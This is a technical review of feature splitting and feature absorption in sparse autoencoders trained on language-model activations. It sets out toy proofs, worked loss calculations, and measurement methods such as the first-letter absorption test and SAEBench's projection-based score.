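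An SAE might learn a latent for a pair of features it already represents before it learns one for a new feature. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each active latent, and missing a feature adds an error of 1. Features A and B already have latents and occur together on 5% of inputs. A latent for the pair would save one activation on each of those inputs, lowering the average loss by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. Feature C has no latent and is present on 0.4% of inputs. A latent for C would replace an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1 on those inputs, lowering the average loss by $0.004 \times 0.9 = 0.0036$. The pair latent lowers the loss more even though it adds no information, so the SAE learns it and leaves C unrepresented.

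Much of the early evidence fits both accounts. Split latents may point in similar directions because the model's own features do, or because several combinations share a part such as "the". The latents' different predictions don't settle the matter either, since "the" and "algebra" could together make "subgroup" more likely without a third feature for the combination. The London boroughs may be missing because common combinations had taken up the available latents, or because training made poor use of the dictionary, where about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

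Other evidence weighs against treating the finest latents as the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset from Makelov and colleagues on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. The features that generated the data had no finer levels for the extra latents to find. Makelov and colleagues also studied a task in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives something. The order of the two names is a single yes-or-no attribute, but it was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate groups of prompts with no discernible meaning. If those latents were true features, each should have its own role in the model's computation, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they do.

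Dorrell's objection is based on a mathematical study of the best solutions for a dictionary with an L1 penalty, with no assumptions about how the data arose. In such a solution, no latent fires only when another does. A general "base64" latent with a "digits in base64" latent nested inside it would break this rule, while mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy it. So the disappearance of a general latent is not evidence that the language model lacks the general concept.

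Dorrell also showed that as the dictionary becomes extremely wide, the latents keep dividing the data until every ray (a set of activation vectors that differ only in length) has its own latent. A dictionary that lists the training data in this way is hard to reconcile with the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues. However, the proof guarantees this outcome only once there are $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activation vectors, or about 500,000 latents for 1,000 vectors. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training examples, and many use other sparsity rules, so splitting at practical sizes could still pick out some distinctions that the model makes.

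A split alone is weak evidence that the language model has finer features. The evidence would be stronger if researchers intervened on the split latents and found that they play different roles. Small dictionaries don't necessarily find the basic features either, because the same kind of loss shapes both small and large dictionaries.

### Splitting along a continuum

Both sides of this dispute assume that the model has a definite list of features. Some features may instead be continuous "feature manifolds", like the circle on which a model places the days of the week. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how such manifolds would affect a dictionary as it grows.

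They treated training as a problem of sharing out $N$ latents among features:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. If a feature is either present or absent, one latent represents it and a second adds nothing. An SAE should then give one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features. This agrees with the link between frequency and coverage that Templeton and colleagues observed.

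Manifolds behave differently because an SAE can keep dividing them into smaller pieces. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the latents divided it into arcs, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. These latents would look like ever finer versions of a concept, even though a circle has no correct number of arcs. An SAE might also represent a common manifold with latents that it could have used for rare features.

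How serious this is depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the number of features covered grows as dictionary size to the power 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the other latents were used to represent the manifold.

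Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their results suggest otherwise. The slow decline appeared when every point on the manifold was equally far from the origin. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Latents that share a small manifold should also have nearly identical decoder directions, but they found few such latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, they examined the latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and in every case the neighbour was dead. Large-scale division of manifolds therefore seems possible in theory but unlikely to explain most of the splitting in these SAEs.

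*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether the number of features found stops growing as the dictionary grows. It used a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be, and dictionaries from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off, although a penalty of 10 suppressed them altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising at every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. The number can therefore level off in principle, but this depends on the penalty, and nobody knows how to choose the penalty for a language model, where the true number of features is unknown.

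The training objective also affects the level of detail in methods that decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divided the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into components, which were trained so that as few as possible mattered for any one output. A single component could still combine several unrelated mechanisms, so the paper added a penalty on components that mattered for many inputs, to favor splitting them into narrower ones. Of the 38,912 components available, about 10,000 remained in use. This was a single decomposition, so it doesn't show whether the number in use would level off if more were available.

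### Detecting a split, and when it does harm

Stitching compares two dictionaries, but researchers can also look for a split inside one. Chanin and colleagues used $k$-sparse probes for first letters, raising $k$ from 1 to 15. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after inspecting examples in which a split had raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

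In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the letter L split clearly into two latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". F1 for L rose sharply between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ because neither latent covers the letter alone. F1 for N hardly changed, so a single latent was enough. Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0 across the SAEs they tested on this model.

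That trend seems to conflict with the result on the artificial task, where a weak sparsity penalty produced the splitting. But Chanin and colleagues counted the latents needed to recognise one known concept, while the artificial-task experiment counted all the features an SAE appeared to find. A stronger penalty could reduce the total number of features and still favour specific latents over general ones.

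The split between "l" and "L" does little harm. Both latents are easy to find and label, and a researcher who wants to detect the letter can check whether either one fires. Some tasks might need the distinction. The base64 split is similar, since the three latents together cover the original concept, but a researcher would have to ablate all three to remove base64 from the model's activations.

Splitting becomes a problem when it produces many latents or ones that are hard to interpret, like the ten or more latents for the order of two names. Composition causes a similar problem. In the example with colours and shapes, a researcher would need to find all three "blue" combinations to detect every blue shape.

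The probe test also misses any piece that covers less than about 6% of the concept, even with perfect latents. Suppose one latent catches 80% of the tokens that start with a given letter and never fires on others. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89, so a second latent that catches the rest raises F1 by 0.11 and the test reports a split. If the first latent catches 95%, its F1 is already 0.97 and the second can add less than 0.03, so the test reports no split.

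A single word such as "short" easily falls below that limit, so the probe test can miss feature absorption, in which the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

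## Why training for sparsity produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues, who named feature absorption, describe two changes that happen together. The encoder of a parent latent, such as "starts with S", stops responding when a particular child feature, such as "short", is present, and the child latent's decoder takes on the parent direction.

The second change distinguishes absorption from an ordinary miss. When the parent latent fails to fire and no other latent supplies its direction, the reconstruction gets worse, and training pushes the parent to fire. Absorption doesn't produce this error because another latent supplies the parent's direction.

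### Four features and four latents

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data using an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00003. The data had four features, whose directions were orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present.

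When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then changed one thing. The second feature still appeared on 5% of inputs, but only when the first was also present, which made it a child of the first. After training on these data, the latents behaved as follows:

| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | The parent is present and the child is absent | Parent direction |
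| Child latent | The child is present | Parent direction + child direction |
| Each of the other two | Its own feature is present | Its own direction |

The two unrelated features came out as cleanly as before. The parent latent's decoder was also a perfect match for the parent feature.

This experiment rules out several other explanations. Each feature was as frequent as before, so frequency can't account for the change. The feature directions didn't overlap and the SAE had a latent available for every feature, so absorption doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents. Co-occurrence alone isn't enough either. In the independent version, the first two features co-occurred by chance on 1.25% of inputs (0.25 × 0.05). But the second feature appeared without the first on another 3.75%, and a latent that always added both directions would have been wrong on those inputs, which don't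 exist in the hierarchical version.

### The proof

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $s$ be the parent direction and $w$ the child direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. The child never appears alone. The proof considers a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

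$$e_p = s - \delta w, \qquad d_p = s, \qquad e_c = w, \qquad d_c = w + \delta s.$$

Here $e_p$ and $d_p$ are the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions, and $e_c$ and $d_c$ are the child latent's. The autoencoder has no offsets and sets negative activations to zero. Each latent represents one feature at $\delta = 0$, and absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$.

If only the parent is present, then $x = s$. The parent latent fires at $(s - \delta w)^\top s = 1$ and the child latent at $w^\top s = 0$, so the reconstruction is $s$. If both are present, then $x = s + w$. The parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, which gives

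$$\hat{x} = (1 - \delta)s + (w + \delta s) = s + w.$$

The child latent adds back exactly the amount of $s$ that the parent latent leaves out. If neither feature is present, both latents are inactive. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$.

The L1 penalty does change. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average is

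$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

This average falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the four-feature experiment, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, so it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The result holds for any positive penalty coefficient and for any child that ever occurs. A smaller coefficient weakens the incentive to absorb, but reconstruction is equally good at every $\delta$, so the reconstruction term does not oppose absorption. With the coefficient from the experiment, full absorption lowers the loss by only 0.0000015 per input on average, but the SAE still learned it.

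There is a possible objection to the algebra. The child's decoder direction $w + \delta s$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows, so the saving might come only from the scaling loophole in the L1 penalty. If every decoder direction has to have length 1, which closes the loophole, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to make the same contribution, and the two activations add up to

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

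The sum still falls throughout, from 2 to about 1.41. In the experiment's terms, the average penalty drops from 0.30 to about 0.27. Fixing the lengths therefore makes the reduction about two-fifths smaller, but the incentive for absorption remains.

### Outside the one-parameter family

The proof compares SAEs that differ only in $\delta$. It doesn't find the best of all possible SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues assume in their conclusion that training stays within this family.

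For the two features taken alone, the triangle inequality shows that no exact reconstruction has a lower L1 penalty than full absorption. If every decoder direction has length 1 and the decoder has no offset, the reconstruction can't be longer than the sum of the activations. Since $s + w$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructing it exactly takes activations that add up to at least 1.41. Full absorption achieves this minimum, and also the minimum of 1 for the parent alone. The argument doesn't extend to all four features, because the independent ones also occur in combinations, and the SAE has too few latents to give each combination its own.

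Dorrell's rule that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another does is more general. It comes from a condition that any solution must meet if small changes can't improve it. Take two latents, $a$ and $b$, and look only at inputs on which $a$ is silent. Divide $b$'s activation on each of these inputs by its average over all inputs. For decoder directions at an angle $\theta$, Dorrell's condition for a pair then amounts to

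$$\min \frac{z_b}{\bar{z}_b} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max \frac{z_b}{\bar{z}_b}.$$

Suppose that $a$ is a parent latent without gaps and $b$ is its child. The child never fires when the parent is inactive, so both ends of the range are 0. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which rules out a child with its own direction. As in the proof, this is because the parent is active wherever the child fires, so some of the parent's activation can always move to the child.

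The absorbed solution passes the test. In the four-feature experiment with unit-length decoders, the child latent now fires at 20 times its own average while the parent latent is inactive, so the range runs from 0 to 20. The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and $1 - 0.71 = 0.29$ lies well inside that range. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the other children".

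Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. On text unlike the training data, such as French Wikipedia or code, violations appeared and tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on every French input that activated a latent for "as" or "like". The test is lenient, because a single input on which the child fires strongly by itself can satisfy the condition. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so an SAE that meets it may not be optimal.

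Training might also end in absorption even when a better solution exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects absorption to partial minima, points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't lower the loss. In its example, one latent fires only for border collies and another for the other three dog breeds. The paper proves that a hierarchy of concepts makes such patterns possible and argues that this is why absorption persists even with careful training.

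### Partial absorption

In the proof, every feature has strength 1, so the child latent can add a fixed amount of the parent direction. Real features probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, the parent latent no longer switched off completely when the child was present. They called this partial absorption. They also saw it when they kept the strength fixed but relaxed the hierarchy, so that 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent.

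| Experiment | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies in strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes appears alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first set of values fits the family from the proof with $\delta$ at about 0.78. Subtracting 0.78 from the parent's strength gives 0.22, 0.12 and −0.03, and the negative value becomes zero. The child latent fires at 1.27, which matches the predicted $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$.

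The SAE doesn't reach full absorption because the parent latent can add to the parent direction but can't subtract from it. At $\delta = 1$, the child latent would always add a full unit of the parent direction, which is too much whenever the parent's strength is below 1. At $\delta = 0.78$, the parent latent can supply the rest on most inputs. The sparsity penalty is still lower than in the clean solution, because the two activations add up to about 1.49 instead of 2.

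An identity gives the exact limit. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child strength $b$, then

$$a s + b w = (a - \delta b)s + b(w + \delta s).$$

The right-hand side describes two latents with absorption $\delta$, and it works only if $a - \delta b$ is never negative, so $\delta$ can't exceed the smallest ratio of parent strength to child strength in the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that their assumptions differ here from those of Chanin and colleagues, because they let the child be stronger than the parent. If the ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero, any absorption makes the reconstruction imperfect. An L1 penalty could still make some absorption worthwhile despite a small reconstruction error.

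With the second set of values, the fitted $\delta$ is about 0.33. Absorption now causes an error on inputs where the child appears alone, because the child latent also adds some of the parent direction. At an activation of 0.95, it adds about 0.30. The squared error grows with $\delta^2$, while the L1 penalty falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. For a small enough $\delta$, the drop in the penalty is larger than the added error, so a little absorption lowers the total loss even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. The amount of absorption that minimizes the loss depends on the penalty and on how often the child appears alone.

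Absorption therefore doesn't require strict implication. An "adjective" latent could fire weakly on "short" even though the word is sometimes a verb. Weak firing is less of a problem than not firing at all, since a researcher who counts any activation above zero would still detect the feature. But a researcher who sets a higher threshold, or uses the activation to measure how strongly a concept is present, would get the wrong answer.

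### Counting active latents

The incentive is different in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs because sparsity depends on the number of active latents instead of their summed activations. When both features are present, two latents stay active until absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$, so partial absorption does not improve sparsity. In the four-feature experiment, the average number of active latents for the pair would stay at 0.30 until $\delta$ reached 1 and then drop to 0.25. With JumpReLU, the drop would come slightly earlier, when the parent latent's activation fell below its threshold.

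In TopK methods, the pressure toward absorption comes from reconstruction, because when absorption makes one latent unnecessary, another can be active in its place. Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK on 12 orthogonal features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, or 24% overall. The other ten features were independent, and each was present on 15% of inputs. With an average of two active latents allowed per input, the SAE showed clear absorption.

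The numbers explain why. An average input contains

$$10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$$

features. An SAE with one latent per feature would need 2.14 active latents on average and may use only 2, so it has to leave some features out. Full absorption saves one latent on 24% of inputs, which lowers the requirement to 1.90. The absorbed solution fits within the limit and the clean one doesn't.

By the same arithmetic, a limit of three would remove the pressure in this example. Peng and colleagues make this argument more generally, using a "pet" feature with "dog" and "cat" as its children. With one latent available, the best choice is a latent close to "pet" that fires on all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the SAE can represent the parent and both children separately, but only if two latents can be active on the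 same input. Under a tighter limit, the combined latents remain.

They prove that a large enough SAE will have latents that fire with the parent and with each child, as long as the family is common enough in the data. The proof assumes that the limit on active latents matches the number of features an input can contain, and that parent and child strengths vary widely relative to each other. The second assumption is needed because a looser limit only removes the reward for absorption. If the strengths were fixed, the absorbed solution would still reconstruct everything perfectly, and training would not favor the clean solution over it.

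To test the prediction, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. In each SAE, they found the latent that best matched the prefix "a" and measured how often it fired on inputs with the prefix "ab". Its recall on these inputs was 0.96 in the SAE with 512 latents, 0.24 with 2,048 latents and 0.95 with 131,072. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" also contained part of the "a" direction, as expected under absorption.

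The largest SAE also had a looser limit, with 128 active latents per input compared with 32 in the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the looser limit, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limits that are too strict. If so, TopK absorption depends partly on the chosen limit, although researchers can't look up the right one for a language model. Adjusting the L1 penalty would not help in the same way, because the proof shows that any positive coefficient favours absorption when strengths are fixed.

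*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports experiments on other artificial data with hierarchical features, in which the SAEs neither recovered the full set of features nor merged parents with children by the paper's definition. In each run, at most 3.6% of the true features had a latent of their own with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Experiments with four or twelve orthogonal features show clearly what the loss rewards, but they are a weaker guide to what SAEs learn when there are many features with overlapping directions.

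### Tying the encoder to the decoder

At full absorption, the parent latent's encoder direction is $s - w$ and its decoder direction is $s$. Tied weights rule out this difference in the simple case because they force each latent to use the same direction for both.

A tied parent latent with direction $s$ has a reading of 1 on both $s$ and $s + w$, so an offset can only silence it on both inputs or on neither. If its direction were $s - w$, its readings on the two inputs would differ, but it would also add $-w$ to the reconstruction whenever it fired.

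Suppose the SAE used absorption anyway, with tied directions $s$ for the parent latent and $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ for the child latent. On an input with both features, the parent latent would fire at 1 and the child latent at 1.41, giving a reconstruction of $2s + w$ and a squared error of 1. The clean solution reconstructs the same input without error. Its L1 penalty is higher than that of untied absorption, but with a small coefficient the difference is far too small to offset a squared error of 1.

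Toy experiments support this reasoning. With tied weights, the four-feature SAE recovered the parent and child separately. A tied-weight SAE trained on ten features in nine dimensions did too, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses tied weights and lists preventing absorption as one advantage, while accepting that reconstruction may be worse.

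The main argument against tying is that a tied encoder can't freely subtract the interference between overlapping features such as "cat" and "happy". Tying also doesn't prevent other kinds of mixing. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that a tied SAE with too few latents still mixes a parent with its child, in this case because doing so reduces reconstruction error.

Since absorption makes the encoder and decoder differ, Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the difference to detect it. They add that there may be other reasons for such a difference, and Cao and colleagues supply one. In their two-latent model, with $k = d_p^\top d_c$ as before, training leads to a parent encoder of approximately

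$$e_p \approx d_p - \tfrac{k}{2} d_c.$$

The parent's encoder subtracts part of the child's direction here too, but only to avoid counting the shared part twice, and the parent latent can stay active. A negative child component in a parent's encoder is therefore a reason to check for absorption, but isn't enough to establish it.

### When the parent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a family such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapses into a single "fruit" direction and the SAE loses the differences between the children. In Chanin and colleagues' usage, the child latents survive and the parent latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

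Their model gives child $i$ the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. Here $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is the part specific to that child, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. All of the $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. If $k$ children are present in a set $A$, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} u_i = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in A} r_i.$$

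The parent direction therefore gets stronger with each child, whereas in the four-feature experiment it had the same strength with or without the child.

The loss is the squared error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active latent. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly and pays $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a parent latent pays $\lambda$ once, but it misses all $k$ specific parts. Because these are at right angles, their squared lengths add up to an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

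$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With three children present and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$. At a sparsity penalty of 0.6 per active latent, the loss is 1.8 with the child latents and 2.1 with the parent, so the child latents are favored. At a penalty of 0.9, the loss is 2.7 with the child latents and 2.4 with the parent, so the parent is favored. The threshold is 1.0 for two children and approaches 0.5 as the number of children grows, so families whose members often appear together are the most likely to collapse into the parent latent.

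Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also consider a mixture, in which the parent latent fires along with latents for some of the specific parts. With three children and two active latents, the mixture has a lower loss than the parent alone only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and a lower loss than the child latents only if $\lambda$ is above 1.0, so it can't beat both. The theorem leaves out a latent for the exact combination "apple + banana + pear", which would reconstruct the input perfectly with a loss of $\lambda$. A dictionary with room for every common combination would do better than either of the two the theorem compares.

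Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data in 30 settings, and it predicted the switch to within 15% in all of them. This test gives limited support, because it only calculated the loss for the same two options and didn't train an SAE. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 of the settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted limit in 12. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

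*HiPACE* separates the two meanings in an appendix and says that the theorem doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. For example, with first letters, a token is only one word, so at most one child of "starts with S" is present at a time and $k = 1$. The loss is then $\lambda$ with the child latent and $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ with the parent latent, so in this model no sparsity penalty would make the parent replace "short".

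## How absorption is measured in language models, and how common it is

In the four-feature experiment, Chanin and colleagues knew which features were present in every input, so they could see when a parent latent failed to fire. Nobody knows this for a language model, so researchers looking for absorption have to choose a concept that they can label with certainty and that the model clearly represents. They also have to show that another latent supplies the missing direction, because a latent can fail to fire for other reasons.

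### The first-letter task

First letters suit this purpose because a word's spelling determines the correct answer. Chanin and colleagues used the same kind of prompt as for their probes, and every word in it was a single token made only of English letters. Gemma 2 2B named the first letter with high accuracy regardless of token length, although it spelled out whole words less accurately as tokens got longer.

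The researchers studied SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model updates and passes on. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the letter's probe. Picking the latent with a one-latent sparse probe instead gave almost the same F1 scores.

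Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first 13 layers and 50–100 in the last 13. The sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z, while F1 for other letters peaked at an L0 of around 30–50. Absorption explains some of the tokens that the sparsest SAEs missed.

### Which latent fires on "short"

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", has an F1 of 0.81. It comes from a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and only on variants of that word, including "SHORT", so a researcher looking at its strongest activations would label it "short".

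Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the other words that start with S. If latent 6510 has a similarity of 0.6 and fires at strength 1, it adds 0.6 along the probe direction, and latent 1085 adds the same amount (0.12 × 5).

Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one by one to test whether the model uses what latent 1085 adds, which this calculation doesn't show. Ablating latent 1085 cut the correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

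Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", and that part of its direction might have caused the effect. To check, the researchers repeated the ablation after removing the probe direction $p$ from the latent's decoder direction $d$:

$$d' = d - (d^\top p)\,p.$$

Ablating the latent now removed everything it added except the part along the probe, and this had no significant effect on the model's answer. The answer depended on the part along the probe, even though that part makes up only about 1.4% of the squared length of $d$ (the cosine similarity is 0.12, and 0.12² = 0.0144).

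The two ablations are strong evidence of absorption on this word. The model uses the "starts with S" direction to name the letter, but in the SAE's reconstruction that direction comes from a latent that seems unrelated to spelling.

### The absorption rate

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a procedure, which they ran for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the $k$-sparse probe test for splits (threshold 0.03), so that an ordinary split doesn't count as absorption.
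2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of the latents with integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the model for every latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest.
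5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

Suppose 1,000 test tokens start with S and the probe identifies 950 of them. The main latents fire on 830 of those and miss 120. On 70 of the missed tokens, the latent with the largest effect passes the similarity threshold, and on 57 of those 70, its effect also exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is 57/950, or 6%. The main latents have a recall of 87% on the 950 tokens, and absorption accounts for just under half of their misses.

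The other 63 misses may have different causes. In a TopK SAE, for instance, a latent can have a positive reading and still end up at zero because $k$ other latents have higher readings. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. Low recall is therefore a reason to look for absorption, but it doesn't measure it.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples. They judged that any similarity threshold from 0 to 0.05 and any margin from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about equally well. Most absorbing latents had a similarity of 0.05–0.15, so the similarity threshold mainly screens out irrelevant latents. The researchers also tried comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. In the first four layers, this gave slightly higher absorption rates and a nearly identical trend.

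The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where several latents absorb the direction together. It also excludes partial absorption, since a token is not counted if a main latent fires on it even weakly.

The ablation test also stops working in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has already copied the first letter from the word to the position where the model answers. Ablating a latent at the word's position therefore changes almost nothing, whether or not absorption has occurred. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues reported rates only for layers 0–17.

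### Rates by width, sparsity and model

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Within Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Both trends fit the toy-model explanation, since using one fewer active latent matters more when an SAE is sparser, and a wider SAE has room for more latents that each cover a single word. The rate had no clear pattern across layers, but it varied widely between letters.

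Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so the researchers also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. For Llama they trained TopK SAEs as well. Absorption occurred in all of these.

The metric may partly explain the trend with L0. When more latents are active, several may share the absorbed direction without any one leading by 1.0, so the measured rate would fall even if absorption didn't. Raising L0 also doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the main latents then lose precision.

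### SAEBench's version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) changed the test for *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, to include cases that the first version leaves out. When they inspected examples by hand, they often found that the main latent still fired weakly or that several latents shared the absorbed direction. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both of these patterns, so the original test would miss most of them.

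Their version uses projections instead of ablations. If $p$ is the probe direction, scaled to length 1, latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,d_i^\top p$ along it. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total from other latents that contribute a positive amount. When $M$ is smaller than $x^\top p$, the amount in the activation vector itself, the token's absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

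Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose $x^\top p = 10$, the main latent contributes 3, and two other latents contribute 5 and 1. The score is 6/9, or 0.67. The original procedure would not count this token, because the main latent fires. If the main latent did not fire, the score would be 1. SAEBench publishes 1 minus the average score, so a higher published number means less absorption.

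This version works at every layer and avoids slow ablations, but it gives no evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and reserve the top for claims supported by interventions. For "short", the projection alone would not have shown whether latent 1085 affected the answer.

Many small contributions can also raise the score. The formula allows minimum thresholds, but SAEBench's default settings count every latent with a positive projection, however many there are. If $x^\top p = 10$, the main latent contributes 7, and 40 unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each, the score is 2/9, or about 0.22, even though none of the 40 has absorbed the concept. SAEBench's average can therefore be well above the share of tokens that the main latents miss, and it isn't comparable with the original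 absorption rate.

The main trends were still the same. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption was lower at higher L0 and increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. Stray contributions should raise the score when more latents are active, so they can't explain why it fell at higher L0. The original ReLU design had the most absorption.

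Results on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly, which would leave the test with less to measure.

Other researchers have since adapted or reused the first-letter test. Cao and colleagues count a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, which excludes letters that the SAE never captured. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, ran the SAEBench version of the test on Gemma 2 2B after removing half of the weights in its main components. Removing a quarter or half of the SAE's own weights barely changed its absorption score, and training a new SAE on the compressed model gave a similar score. Absorption therefore doesn't seem to depend on the fine details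 of an SAE's weights.

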